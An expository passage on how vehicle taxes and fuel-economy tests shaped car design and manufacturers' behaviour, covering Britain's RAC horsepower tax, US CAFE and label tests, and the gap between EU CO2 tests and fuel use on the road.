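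The next table applies the £1 rate to both cars, two German engines of the late 1930s and an imaginary engine, all with four cylinders. The imaginary engine has half the Model T's bore area and twice its stroke, so its displacement (the volume the pistons sweep) is the same.

| Engine | Bore × stroke, inches | Displacement, litres | RAC horsepower | Yearly tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Model T | 3.75 × 4 | 2.9 | 22.5 | £23 |
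| Same displacement, half the bore area | 2.65 × 8 | 2.9 | 11.25 | £12 |
| Austin Seven | 2.2 × 3 | 0.75 | 7.7 | £8 |
| Opel Olympia | 3.15 × 2.91 | 1.5 | 15.9 | £16 |
| Volkswagen, original engine | 2.76 × 2.52 | 1.0 | 12.2 | £13 |

A typical British engine of the Opel's size had a rating of 12, and one of the Volkswagen's size had a rating of 8.

The narrow engine in the second row has half the Model T's rating and, apart from rounding, would be taxed half as much. At the piston speed in the formula, it would also make only half the power. To match the Model T's power it must turn just as fast, so its pistons must travel 2,000 feet a minute instead of 1,000. Nobody built a family car with an eight-inch stroke, but better materials made high piston speeds practical. By the late 1930s engineers often accepted 2,750 feet a minute, and pressures and efficiency had also risen. According to Hodgson,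 the better engines of that time produced three to four times their RAC rating.

### Narrow cylinders

Makers began responding as soon as the 1910 bands took effect. Wolseley's 16-horsepower model of 1906 had a bore and stroke of four inches and an RAC rating of 25.6. The company then brought out a model with a narrower bore and a stroke 1.44 times the bore, whose rating of 15.5 fell just inside the £4 4s band. The stroke of the average British car was 1.12 times its bore in 1907, 1.37 times in 1911 and 1.52 times in 1924.

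Some of this would have happened without the tax, since long strokes were also common abroad in the early 1920s. The stronger evidence is that foreign designers later returned to shorter strokes and the British did not. Clausager compared small engines on sale in 1938–39 and found that the stroke-to-bore ratio averaged 1.56 in 13 British engines and 1.19 in 16 from the Continent. Germany had taxed displacement, which gave designers no reason to prefer narrow cylinders, and abolished its car tax in 1933.

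Narrow bores had mechanical drawbacks. Better petrol let engines compress the fuel more and get more work from it, but higher compression worked best with valves above the cylinder, where a narrow bore leaves little room for them. By 1939 only two of Britain's six big makers, Morris and Vauxhall, had adopted overhead valves, and Morris had not done so on its smallest car. Long strokes also wear an engine faster at a given speed. German designers chose short strokes partly so that engines would survive sustained driving on the new motorways. Bennett, however, told the Commons that struggling to get power from small bores had taught British engineers lessons they later used in aircraft engines.

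The tax also increased the number of models, because makers wanted a car for every popular rating. By 1936 Morris had eight models, rated from 8 to 25 horsepower, though it saved money by using the same basic engine with different bores. In 1947 one MP told the Commons that the parts maker Lucas was supplying 68 kinds of distributor and 133 kinds of headlamp for 58 British cars.

### Small cars and American competition

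Historians disagree about whether the tax also made British cars small. Roy Church, quoted by Clausager, called the idea that the tax created Britain's light car "without foundation", because such cars existed before 1920 and French and German designers built similar engines. William Plowden held that the tax was already basic to the industry's strategy by 1920. Clausager replies to Church that the 1910 tax came early enough to influence the first light cars, and that France and Germany also taxed engines in the 1920s.

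The economists G. Maxcy and A. Silberston calculated that in the late 1930s the tax on a 12-horsepower car was only £3 a year more than on an 8-horsepower one. That was a small sum for the buyer of a new car, but it mattered more to someone earning £4 or £5 a week who had bought a used car for £50. Insurance and petrol also cost more for larger cars, so the tax was one of several reasons to buy a small one. Its effect was clearest on large second-hand cars. Bennett recalled trying to give away a 25-horsepower Sunbeam before the war, when only a cab driver would take it.

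The tax gave British makers some protection from American cars, which had large, wide-bored engines. Clausager considers it the main reason the Morris Cowley, rated at 12 horsepower, overtook the Model T as Britain's most popular car even though the Morris cost more to buy. An import duty could not have had this effect, because the Model T was assembled in Manchester. For imported cars, the duty of a third of their value probably mattered more than the horsepower tax. A Labour government removed the duty in 1924, and imports almost doubled the next year, from about 25,000 to 50,000, although the horsepower tax stayed the same. Imports fell just as sharply when the duty returned.

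American companies also learned to build for the formula. Ford's first car from its new Dagenham factory, in 1931, was the Model A, with a narrow-bore engine of 14.9 horsepower for British buyers instead of the usual 23.8. It sold poorly, but the 8-horsepower Model Y, which followed in 1932, sold very well.

### The dispute over exports

Manufacturers complained for years that the tax damaged exports. In November 1929 a deputation led by Sir Herbert Austin asked a minister to abolish the tax but keep the import tariff, according to the Papers Past article *Manufacturers Lay Troubles Before Minister*. Manufacturers argued that Australia, South Africa and other distant markets needed larger engines, which they could not build cheaply without selling them in quantity at home. Morris's sales fit this argument. In 1935–37 it sold two almost identical cars with ratings of 10 and 12. British buyers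 preferred the 10 by about two to one, although it was only £5 cheaper, while Morris exported hardly any 10s.

A motoring writer in The Spectator (1928) blamed the outdated formula for much of the trouble but doubted that repeal would now increase overseas sales. Americans had the advantage of a huge home market. British output was still less than a tenth of American output in 1937, according to Scott (2021), and British prices were almost 50 per cent higher in 1928. Bowden and Turner, in *The Demand for Consumer Durables in the United Kingdom*, argue that British demand was too weak for price cuts from large-scale production to create a mass market. If they are right, abolishing the tax would not by itself have lowered British makers' costs to American levels.

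Clausager argues that the tax even helped exports of small cars, which American companies chose not to make. Britain exported 18.5 per cent of its cars in 1934–38, while the United States exported 5.9 per cent, and Britain's share of the Australian market rose from 28 to 41.5 per cent between 1934 and 1939. But the United States still exported almost three times as many cars, and about 80 per cent of British exports went to the Empire, where some governments charged lower tariffs on British goods.

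Neville Chamberlain, then Chancellor, cut the rate by a quarter from 1935, partly to encourage exports, but a later Chancellor reported in 1939 that exports of powerful cars had not grown as hoped. The cut was a weak test of how the tax affected exports, because the tax on a 25-horsepower car was still two and a half times that on a 10-horsepower car. On this evidence, the tax probably held back exports of larger cars and may have helped those of small ones, but nobody has shown which effect was greater.

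### The flat duty

Britain badly needed export earnings after the war, and the case for larger cars won. The wartime government had decided in December 1944 to tax displacement instead of bore, at £1 per 100 cubic centimetres, and the change took effect for new cars in January 1947. The new tax no longer rewarded narrow cylinders, but it still penalised large engines. By April the Chancellor, Hugh Dalton, was complaining that many of the manufacturers who had wanted the change now wanted something else (Hansard 1947).

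In June 1947 Dalton accepted that only a uniform fee would "divorce design from taxation", and announced a duty of £10 for every new car from January 1948, the amount already due on an 8-horsepower car. He rejected a higher petrol tax because it would raise the cost of buses and goods transport. To protect revenue, he doubled the purchase tax on cars costing £1,000 or more and kept cars registered before 1947 on the old formula of 25s per horsepower. Moving those cars to the flat rate would have cost £5.5 million in 1948, according to Hansard (1947). The owner of an old 10-horsepower car therefore paid £12 10s, while the owner of a new 20-horsepower car paid £10. An MP protested that this made one law for the rich and another for the poor (Hansard, 1949).

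Long-stroke engines remained typical for some years after the change, but Ford's 1959 Anglia had a one-litre engine with a bore of 81 millimetres and a stroke of only 48. The RAC formula would have rated it at 16.3 horsepower, twice the figure for a pre-war British engine of similar displacement.

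## Fuel economy in the United States: one test for the label and the fleet limit

American carmakers advertised fuel economy long before any government agency measured it. In April 1953 Les Viland drove a six-cylinder Ford to Sun Valley, Idaho, and won the Mobilgas Economy Run with an average of 27.0335 miles per gallon (mpg), according to John Heitmann's *Your Mileage May Differ* (2009). The contests ran from 1936 to 1968, and Heitmann calls them the largest public relations effort by any corporation just after the Second World War. Motoring officials supervised the driving, so the figures were probably genuine, but ordinary motorists did not drive like Viland. In *Take That Lead Out of Your Shoes*, an article on the 1951 run, Peter Kyropoulos called the results "the gospel according to the advertising department" and said they showed a car's "potential performance". The organisers also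 created so many classes that almost every maker could claim a win, according to *The 1954 Mobil Economy Run* from Mac's Motor City Garage.

The oil crisis of 1973–74 made mileage a much stronger selling point. Carmakers made more mileage claims and based them on a growing number of tests, the FTC recalled in the Federal Register (1995). In September 1975 the FTC issued a guide asking any advertiser who mentioned fuel economy to give the city and highway estimates of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). This was easier than regulating amplifier watts a year earlier, because the EPA was already running a standard test.

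EPA launched a fuel economy label for new cars in 1974. In 1975 Congress passed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, which made the label compulsory and created Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards, which set a minimum average for all the cars a maker sells in a year. Congress wanted to raise the average for new cars from 13.6 mpg in 1974 to 27.5 by model year 1985, according to DieselNet's *USA*, a summary of the standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) administers the standards, but EPA measures the cars, and it used the same two laboratory tests for the label and the fleet average.

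### The city and highway tests

The city test was originally a pollution test. A car stands with its driving wheels on rollers, and a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds that imitates a commute in Los Angeles in the mid-1960s. The run covers about 11 miles, with stops, idling and a cold start, at an average of 21 miles an hour. Technicians collect the exhaust and use its carbon content to calculate how much fuel the engine burned.

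EPA developed the highway test in 1974 to represent a mix of interstate and rural driving. It covers about 10 miles without a stop, at an average of 48 miles an hour and a top speed of 60.

The city and highway tests both take place at about 75°F (24°C) with the air conditioning off. The hardest acceleration in either test is 3.3 miles an hour per second, which would take a car from 0 to 60 in about 18 seconds. Drivers in the 1970s already accelerated harder than that, but the rollers used to test cars at the time could not handle it.

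The combined figure assumes that 55 per cent of miles are in the city and 45 per cent on the highway:

combined mpg = 1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ city mpg + 0.45 ÷ highway mpg)

This is a harmonic mean, which averages the fuel used per mile and then converts the result back to miles per gallon. Suppose a car gets 30 mpg in the city test and 45 in the highway test. It uses 55 ÷ 30 = 1.83 gallons over 55 city miles and 45 ÷ 45 = 1 gallon over 45 highway miles. Dividing the total of 100 miles by 2.83 gallons gives 35.3 mpg. An ordinary weighted average would give 36.75, which is too high because the car burns more fuel on each city mile.

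EPA averages a maker's fleet in the same way. A company that sells equal numbers of a 20-mpg car and a 40-mpg car has a fleet average of 26.7 mpg, not 30. Improving the 20-mpg car by 10 per cent, to 22 mpg, raises the average to 28.4, while improving the other car by 10 per cent, to 44 mpg, raises it only to 27.5. A given percentage improvement therefore raises the average most when it is made to the least efficient cars, where it also saves the most fuel.

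### Two corrections to the label

Drivers soon found that they were not getting the mileage on the sticker, and EPA called the difference the "shortfall". The labels for model years 1975 to 1978 showed both city and highway figures. EPA first responded to the shortfall by dropping the highway figure, which was the less accurate of the two, and renaming the city figure "EPA estimate" until it could find a better solution. Carmakers went on advertising the highway figure. In the rule that finally changed the label, EPA reported that by 1984 the highway figure overstated mileage outside towns by more than 20 per cent on average.

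From model year 1985, makers had to cut the city result by 10 per cent and the highway result by 22 per cent, and print the reduced figures on the label. The car in the example would show 27 mpg city and 35.1 mpg highway, or 30.1 mpg combined.

General Motors opposed the change because its data showed that drivers achieved the existing estimate on average. EPA conceded that this was roughly true, but only because average mileage across city and highway driving happened to match the city test result. Most buyers thought the estimate was for city driving, partly because companies, including General Motors, advertised a separate highway figure.

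Volkswagen objected more convincingly that a uniform cut was unfair to makers whose cars had a smaller shortfall. EPA accepted that makers might differ but said it could not collect enough data for separate corrections. A maker with a favourable record might also exploit it later. The White House budget office worried about variation between drivers, so the new labels gave a range of about 15 per cent either side of each estimate, which covered roughly three-quarters of drivers. According to *The Fuel Economy Label* (1985), a case study of the rule, this supposedly uncontroversial correction took at least nine years of work and negotiation.

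By the 2000s the flat cuts were out of date. Congress had abolished the national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and about 28 per cent of driving was now faster than 60, the highway test's top speed. Only about a fifth of miles were driven at between 70 and 80°F. In 2005 Congress ordered EPA to take account of speed, acceleration, temperature and air conditioning. The agency's solution, which it published in the Federal Register (2006), was to add three tests that it already used for emissions:

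| Test | Average speed, mph | Top speed, mph | Hardest acceleration, mph per second | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 21 | 58 | 3.3 | 75°F |
| Highway | 48 | 60 | 3.3 | 75°F |
| Fast, aggressive driving | 48 | 80 | 8.5 | 75°F |
| Air conditioning | 22 | 55 | 5.1 | 95°F, 40% humidity |
| Cold weather | 21 | 58 | 3.3 | 20°F |

EPA weights the five results by how often drivers meet each set of conditions, then subtracts another 9.5 per cent for things that a laboratory cannot easily reproduce, such as hills, wind and soft tyres. Makers could use the new method from model year 2008. Until 2011 they could instead apply a sliding scale of cuts that EPA had derived from five-test data on 615 vehicles. From 2011 they had to use the new method, except for models where the two methods gave nearly the same result.

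EPA expected the average city figure to fall by about 12 per cent and the highway figure by about 8 per cent. It expected hybrids' city figures to fall by 20 to 30 per cent. Hybrids recover energy when they brake, and the old tests favoured them by including only gentle braking, an advantage that the earlier flat cut had not removed.

Honda complained that the three added tests were so extreme that they would produce worse estimates than a uniform correction. EPA replied that Honda had supplied no data to support this. The agency did not claim that the new label would be right for every driver. It kept all the testing in the laboratory because it wanted tests that anyone could repeat, whereas the results of an economy run or a magazine's road test vary with the driver and the weather.

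The advertising rules followed changes to the label, sometimes slowly. The FTC proposed a matching change to its guide in 1985 and formally adopted it in 1995, though advertisers had been free to use it in the meantime. A maker could still quote its own test results, but in print the EPA estimate had to appear in type at least twice as large.

### The fleet standard keeps the 1975 test

Neither correction touched the fleet standard. Under the U.S. Code, EPA must measure passenger cars for that purpose with the procedures it used for model year 1975, or with procedures that give comparable results. Congress exempted the label from this requirement, so EPA could correct one figure and had to leave the other alone. The example car now has two official combined figures:

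| Use | City | Highway | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet standard, all years | 30 | 45 | 35.3 |
| Label, model years 1985–2007 | 27 | 35.1 | 30.1 |
| Label, from 2008 (approximate) | 23.4 | 32.4 | 26.7 |

The last row assumes cuts of 22 and 28 per cent, close to what EPA's sliding scale gave for ordinary cars. The buyer then sees a figure about 24 per cent below the compliance figure.

The split makes sense because Congress chose 27.5 mpg with a particular test in mind. If EPA had applied its 1985 corrections to the fleet standard too, a maker that had just reached 27.5 would have dropped to about 23.5 and owed a fine without changing its cars. British ministers, who did have the power to change the horsepower formula, refused to do so for much the same reason.

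But the frozen 1975 tests leave out fast driving, hard acceleration, cold weather and air conditioning, so makers have less reason to save fuel in those conditions. EPA had already seen manufacturers design emission controls for the city test and, often, neglect other kinds of driving. In Europe, where one test also served both purposes, makers' tuning opened a much wider gap between test results and fuel economy on the road than in the United States.

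The split also confuses public debate, because a fleet standard of 35 mpg does not mean new cars will average 35 mpg on their window stickers, let alone on the road.

### Hyundai and Kia

The fuel economy figure on a car's label and the one used for the fleet limit start from the same laboratory runs, so they are not independent checks. In November 2012 the South Korean carmakers Hyundai and Kia, which belong to the same group, admitted that the figures on many of their American labels were too high and lowered them.

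The problem was in the road load, the resistance a car meets from the air and the road. A car on laboratory rollers stays in place, so the rollers have to supply this resistance, and the laboratory needs the figure before the test begins. To measure it, a driver takes the car up to speed on a track, shifts into neutral and lets it coast. The faster the car slows down, the greater the force holding it back. A tailwind or warm air makes a car coast further, so the result depends on when and how the maker tests and which runs it keeps. If the maker reports too low a road load, the engine does less work on the rollers and every mileage figure improves. Repeating the laboratory test with the same road load would not reveal the error.

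The US government alleged that the companies had determined road load with methods that broke the official procedure and had picked favourable results instead of averaging many tests. The companies denied the violations, according to the settlement published by the California Air Resources Board (2014).

AFP's *Hyundai, Kia to pay $100 million over fuel economy suit* (2014) reports that Hyundai lowered the combined rating of about a quarter of its 2011–13 vehicles by one or two miles per gallon and reimbursed customers. The same error also counted under EPA's greenhouse gas limits, which had run alongside the fleet standard since model year 2012. A maker whose cars beat those limits earned credits that it could use later or sell. Eric Holder, then Attorney General, said that Hyundai and Kia had claimed unearned credits for about 4.75 million tonnes of greenhouse gases and had promoted the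 inaccurate mileage to customers.

The settlement of November 2014 covered close to 1.2 million vehicles. The companies paid a civil penalty of $100 million, the largest under the Clean Air Act at that time. Of this, $94 million went to the federal government and $6 million to California, according to Climate Case Chart's *United States v. Hyundai Motor Co*. The companies also gave up the credits, which the Justice Department valued at more than $200 million, and agreed to spend about $50 million on preventing a repeat. The penalty, credits and spending together came to roughly $290 a car. The credits were worth twice the penalty, which suggests that the companies had at least as much to gain from a low road load through the compliance figure as through the label.

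### Standards without fines

For most of the fleet standard's history, a maker that missed it owed a fixed sum for each tenth of a mile per gallon its fleet fell short, multiplied by the number of vehicles. Some makers of profitable vehicles that used a lot of fuel paid the penalty instead of meeting the standard, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. Stellantis, the parent company of Chrysler, paid $190.7 million for model years 2019 and 2020.

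In July 2025 Congress cut the maximum fine for missing the fleet average to $0.00 but left the rest of the law in place, so the average was still a legal requirement, as the law firm Sidley explains in *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*. NHTSA then told carmakers that they would face no fines for model years 2022 and later, according to Reuters' *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties* (2025).

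The following year, on 25 September 2026, NHTSA lowered the standards by signing *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), which rewrites them for model years 2022 to 2031. The agency expects a fleet average of 34.9 mpg in 2031, compared with 50.4 under the previous rules, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026). Both are compliance figures. If the example car's percentage reduction applied to the whole fleet, 34.9 mpg would be about 26 on the window sticker, though electric cars make this conversion rough.

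The government argued that the earlier standards exceeded what Congress had authorised and were an illegal mandate for electric cars. St. John (2026), in *Environmental groups sue Trump administration over eased vehicle fuel economy rules*, answered that no rule had required makers to sell electric cars, although the standards gave them a reason to. The government also promised that the average new vehicle would cost $1,300 less. Opponents pointed to the government's own projection that drivers would spend over $1,600 more on fuel over a vehicle's life, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Sued Over Fuel Economy Rollback* (2026). If both numbers are right, buyers would eventually spend more on extra fuel than they had saved on the car.

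That group and four others asked a federal appeals court on 2 October to review the rule, and a coalition of states, counties and cities also sued. Even if the court restores the stricter standards, a carmaker that misses them will owe no fine unless Congress brings the penalties back.

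## European carbon dioxide tests and the widening gap with the road

The European Union used one uncorrected figure for both new-car labels and fleet regulation, and many member states also taxed cars on it. American regulators correct the mileage on a new car's window sticker but not the fleet figure. The European figure is the carbon dioxide (CO2) that a car emits in a laboratory test, in grams per kilometre. Nearly all the carbon in fuel leaves the exhaust as CO2, so the figure also measures fuel consumption. Each litre of petrol that a car burns per 100 kilometres adds about 23 grams per kilometre. Drivers, fuel-card companies and, since 2021, the cars themselves have recorded how much fuel cars use on the road, so this is probably the best-measured gap between a legal metric and ordinary performance.

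### The old test and its tolerances

Until 2017 the official CO2 figure came from the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which regulators last amended in the 1990s. A professional driver took a car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds, imitating first town traffic and then a main road. The run lasted 20 minutes and covered about 11 kilometres. The headlights, radio and air conditioning stayed off, according to *Carmakers' deception game* (2015), a report by the German broadcaster DW. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group that has closely followed the gap, pointed out that the cycle was not designed to measure fuel consumption or CO2 (ICCT 2013).

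The rules did not expressly forbid makers from modifying the cars they sent for testing. The economists Reynaert and Sallee (2016) drew on press and industry accounts in *Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law* to describe how makers removed optional equipment to save weight, took off the side mirrors, taped over gaps in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. A German motoring club told DW that some makers also moved the brake pads away from the discs.

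Several of these tricks lowered the road load, the resistance figure that Hyundai and Kia understated in the United States. European makers also measured it by letting a car coast on a track. In its report on road loads, the Dutch research institute TNO suspected that makers used hard tyres with little tread, specially prepared wheel bearings and test tracks with a favourable surface or slope. The ICCT checked 19 European models and found that makers had understated the load by 7.2 per cent on average and 14.5 per cent in the worst case, according to The Irish Times' *Watchdog labels emission tests faulty*. In the United States, such differences changed fuel consumption by only 1.8 per cent on average.

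Carmakers had little reason to fear a check on their figures. Tietge, Mock and colleagues noted in *From Laboratory to Road* (2017) that carmakers paid the companies that ran the tests. Regulators neither verified nor published the road loads, and they could not fine a carmaker or withdraw a car's approval. When TNO (2016) repeated the official procedure independently, its results were 20 grams per kilometre above the official figures, even before it corrected the road load and the car's weight.

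Most of this was legal, and the ICCT said in 2013 that nothing in its analysis suggested otherwise. In the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, by contrast, the company had installed software that recognised a laboratory test and fully controlled the engine's emissions of nitrogen oxides, a harmful pollutant, only during the test. ICCT research had revealed the excess emissions. Volkswagen recalled millions of diesel cars and paid billions of euros in fines, according to Russel (2024), in *CO2 emissions from cars in the EU 14% higher than manufacturers claim*. The EU was already planning the new test of 2017 when the scandal broke, although Russel presents the test as a response to it.

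### Fleet targets and taxes from 2007

At first, a low CO2 result did little for carmakers beyond helping them sell cars. The law required them to put the figure on labels and in advertisements, but no Europe-wide limit depended on it. In 2007 the EU announced a compulsory limit on the average emissions of each maker's new cars, which it passed into law in 2009 and began to enforce in 2012. The average across all makers had to reach 130 grams per kilometre by 2015 and 95 by 2021. If the makers had left their cars unchanged, they would have owed an average fine of €1,250 per car. Makers of heavier cars got a higher limit, so selling smaller cars helped less than improving the rating of each model.

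Several governments tied car taxes to the CO2 figure at about the same time. France and Spain did so for purchase or registration taxes in 2008, Germany for its annual tax in 2009, and the Netherlands followed in 2010. A lower test result could now save the maker a fine and the customer some tax. Official emissions had fallen by about 1 per cent a year until 2007, and from 2008 they fell by 3 per cent a year. Makers reached the 2015 target two years early.

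### Records from the road

The ICCT first compared official and real figures in 2012, using data on 28,000 cars from Spritmonitor, a free German website where drivers record their fuel purchases and mileage. By 2017 Tietge and colleagues had 14 sources covering 1.1 million cars in eight countries. The sources included company fuel cards, a leasing firm, several websites and car magazines' road tests. For each Spritmonitor car, the researchers divided total fuel by total distance and compared the result with the official rating.

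The average gap between official and on-road carbon dioxide emissions grew from about 9 per cent for cars of 2001 to 42 per cent for those of 2016, when it was 39 per cent for private cars and 45 per cent for company cars. The gap rose over time in every data source. After adding more data, ICCT (2019) put it at 39 per cent for 2017, so it had stopped growing.

The table shows the official EU average alongside an estimate of emissions on the road. Tietge and colleagues made the estimate by applying the Spritmonitor gap to the official figures.

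| Year | Official, g/km | On the road, g/km | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 181 | 6% |
| 2007 | 159 | 181 | 14% |
| 2010 | 140 | 169 | 21% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2016 | 118 | 165 | 40% |

Official emissions fell by 30 per cent over these years, but estimated real emissions fell by about 9 per cent and hardly fell at all after 2010. A buyer in 2016 could expect to spend about €400 a year more on fuel than the official figure implied.

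The German carmakers' association, the VDA, declined several interview requests from DW in 2015, citing "scheduling conflicts". Tietge and colleagues answered two common objections to their figures. One was that if ordinary driving always adds the same number of grams, the gap grows as a percentage because the official figure shrinks. But the difference in grams had itself grown, from 12 to 49, and the gap would have reached 29 per cent even when measured against the official figures of 2001.

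The other objection was that drivers caused the gap. Among Spritmonitor users, the gap was 7 percentage points smaller for those who called their driving economical than for balanced drivers, and 9 points larger for those who called it fast. But the mix of styles hardly changed, and the gap grew in every group. Volunteers who log their fuel may not be typical, so the size of the gap is less certain than its growth. Company fleets, whose drivers had not volunteered, showed the same rise.

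Researchers disagree about how much of the gap came from exploiting the test. Tietge and colleagues cite estimates that more than half came from tolerances in the laboratory and more than a third from road load. They found that the gap often jumped when a maker redesigned a model, which fits the view that makers exploited the test. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review of the research, attributes 10 to 20 per cent to the test's margins, out of a total gap of about 40. If those are percentage points, the margins make up a quarter to a half of the gap. Air conditioning explains some of the rest, since nearly every new car had it and the test left it off. TNO (2016) concluded that no single cause could account for the increase, and excluded factors such as the weather because they had barely changed.

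### Reynaert and Sallee on who gains from gaming

Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee measured the gap using records from a Dutch fuel-card company, whose drivers entered their mileage whenever they bought fuel. After discarding implausible entries, they kept 24 million of 66 million fuel purchases, made by 266,000 drivers. They could compare a 2008 model with a 2009 one driven in the same month, so changes in traffic or weather could not explain the results.

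The gap between test and road was between 12 and 20 per cent for models released from 1998 to 2006 and almost 55 per cent for those of 2014, and it widened for every large maker. An estimated 65 per cent or so of the official improvement in fuel economy was false. The drivers studied mostly had company cars and did not pay for fuel, so they may have driven harder than other people. That would affect the size of the gap but not its growth, unless company drivers changed their driving more than others did.

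Sales labels had shown the same test result for years before 2007. Petrol was expensive in those years, so makers already had a reason to make their cars look more efficient than they were. Reynaert and Sallee built a model to explain why the gap between test and road results grew only later.

In the model, a car uses an amount of fuel x, but buyers and the government see only a rating m. Gaming, g, is the difference between the two. Buyers see through a share α of the gaming, so the lifetime cost they expect is:

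expected cost = price + β × (x − (1 − α)g)

β is the car's lifetime fuel cost per unit of consumption. If α is 0, everyone believes the label, and if it is 1, nobody is fooled by it.

Without a government standard, gaming the test hurts buyers who believe the label. The car looks cheaper to run, so the maker charges more for it, and some people buy a car they would otherwise have rejected. Drivers eventually notice that the car uses more fuel than the label said and may avoid that maker next time, which keeps makers fairly honest.

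A strict standard reverses the effect on price. Suppose, as an invented example, that meeting it honestly adds €600 to the cost of a car and saves the owner €350 in fuel, and that the maker passes on the whole cost. The buyer is €250 worse off than without the standard. If the maker games the test instead, the buyer pays €350 more for fuel but €600 less for the car, and so is €250 better off than with honest compliance. Even a buyer who believed the label can be better off, provided the false rating did not lead to a much worse choice of car.

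The maker keeps gaming until one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

h′(g) = λD + (p − c) × (1 − α)β|D′|

The left side is the cost of a little more gaming, including the risk of a penalty. On the right, λ is the compliance cost that each unit of gaming avoids per car, and D is the number of cars sold. The last term is the profit per car, p − c, times the extra sales from a flattering label. Before the EU standard, λ was zero, so extra sales were the only gain from gaming. A stricter standard raises λ and, under ordinary conditions, increases gaming. Reynaert and Sallee call this their version of Goodhart's law.

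They then estimated demand in the European car market and simulated the effects of gaming. With no standard, gaming that cut apparent fuel costs by 5 per cent left buyers €25 worse off per car. When a standard required a 5 per cent improvement and all makers gamed it, buyers were €200 better off per car than if all had complied honestly. The standard also roughly tripled what a single maker could gain by gaming while its rivals stayed honest.

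These sums leave out the climate damage that the standard was meant to prevent. Reynaert and Sallee valued the emission reductions that did not happen at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014, assuming damage of $40 per ton of carbon. The benefit to buyers also depends on how much honest compliance costs. Reynaert and Sallee (2019) summarised a version in which makers could comply only by selling a different mix of cars. A maker with cheap ways to improve its engines would save less by gaming the tests and have less to pass on to buyers. Still, Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, found that buyers gained on balance over a wide range of assumptions.

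If Reynaert and Sallee are right, regulators cannot rely on customers to punish a manufacturer that games a standard. Nebraska's farmers wanted accurate tractor ratings because exaggerated ones cost them money, but European car buyers could lose money if ratings became accurate. They argue that a fuel tax would avoid this problem, because gaming the test does not reduce the tax on a litre of petrol, and buyers would still want accurate figures.

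### The test of 2017

The EU began to replace the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) in September 2017, and from 2020 every newly registered car needed a WLTP result. The new test lasts 30 minutes, covers about 23 kilometres and includes faster driving. It also accounts for each car's optional equipment. ICCT (2016) predicted that the WLTP would cut the gap by about half but introduce new loopholes.

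*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024) compared official figures with Spritmonitor records for about 162,600 German cars. Cars built in 2018 emitted 32.7 per cent more on the road than under the old test, but only 7.7 per cent more than under the new one. For cars built in 2022, the gap with the new test was 14.1 per cent.

Dividing the 2022 results by 1.21 allows a comparison with 2009, because the new test gives figures about 21 per cent higher for similar cars. On this common basis, official emissions fell by 19.5 per cent between 2009 and 2022, from 146 to 118 grams per kilometre. Emissions on the road fell by 5.8 per cent, from 172 to 162.

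The small gap in 2018 may be partly due to the next round of targets. According to VDA, the limits for 2025 and 2030 are cuts of 15 and 55 per cent from a starting level of 110.1 grams, measured with the new test. So for a few years, a high reading could make later targets easier to meet. The campaign group Transport & Environment had three cars tested independently and found that the old and new tests gave results only 2 per cent apart, while the makers' declared figures for the two tests differed by 19 per cent. Three cars are too few to settle the matter, but the results fit makers having exploited the leeway in the old test and not yet in the new one.

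### Fuel meters in new cars

Since 2021 every new petrol, diesel or hybrid car in the EU has had to carry a meter that records the fuel it uses and the distance it travels over its lifetime. Makers collect the readings wirelessly or when the car is serviced, and since May 2023 national inspectors have collected them at roadworthiness tests. Owners can refuse to share them.

The European Commission published the first results in March 2024, in its *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631*. Petrol cars registered in 2021 emitted 23.7 per cent more carbon dioxide on the road than their official figure, and diesels 18.1 per cent more. The gap for the two together was 21.2 per cent. The Commission had assumed a gap of about 16 per cent when it planned its targets, and said the result was compatible with that assumption.

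But the sample covered only 7 per cent of the cars registered that year, and more than two-fifths of it came from Ford's German company and Mercedes-Benz. Its petrol and diesel cars were about 7 per cent heavier than average, partly because the makers that could read meters wirelessly tended to sell larger cars.

The European Environment Agency has since published more readings. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) analysed about 8 million cars registered from 2021 to 2023. The table gives the gap for petrol and diesel cars, including hybrids that do not plug in.

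| Data from fuel meters | 2021 cars | 2022 cars | 2023 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's first report | 21.2% | | |
| Díaz and colleagues, all cars counted equally | 18.5% | 19% | about 23% |
| Díaz and colleagues, weighted by registrations | 17.7% | 18.3% | 19.2% |

The figure for 2021 cars fell once the sample grew to about two-fifths of the cars registered that year. Data were available for only 13 per cent of the 2023 cars, so their figure of 23 per cent is probably also too high. The weighted row is the best guide and shows a small increase. The European Environment Agency's newest dataset adds cars registered in 2024 and covers just over 9 million cars.

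Over the same three years, drivers' records on Spritmonitor showed a gap of only 11 to 12 per cent. Díaz and colleagues say the reasons for the difference are unclear but think ownership matters most. Spritmonitor users mainly drive private cars, while companies buy around 60 per cent of new cars in Europe, and an earlier ICCT study had found a gap about 8 points larger for company cars than for private ones. On those numbers, ownership would explain nearly 5 of the 5 to 7 points between the two kinds of data. The meter data therefore provided no evidence that the volunteers had exaggerated the gap.

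The Spritmonitor result is also lower than the 14.1 per cent that the ICCT had published for 2022. Díaz and colleagues adopted the Commission's lower figure for the CO2 in a litre of fuel, which alone would reduce 14.1 per cent to about 11 per cent for a petrol car. They also changed the rules for discarding implausible records.

Official emissions of all new cars fell by 28 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while their estimated emissions on the road fell by 15 per cent. Excluding electric cars, estimated road emissions fell by only 1 per cent.

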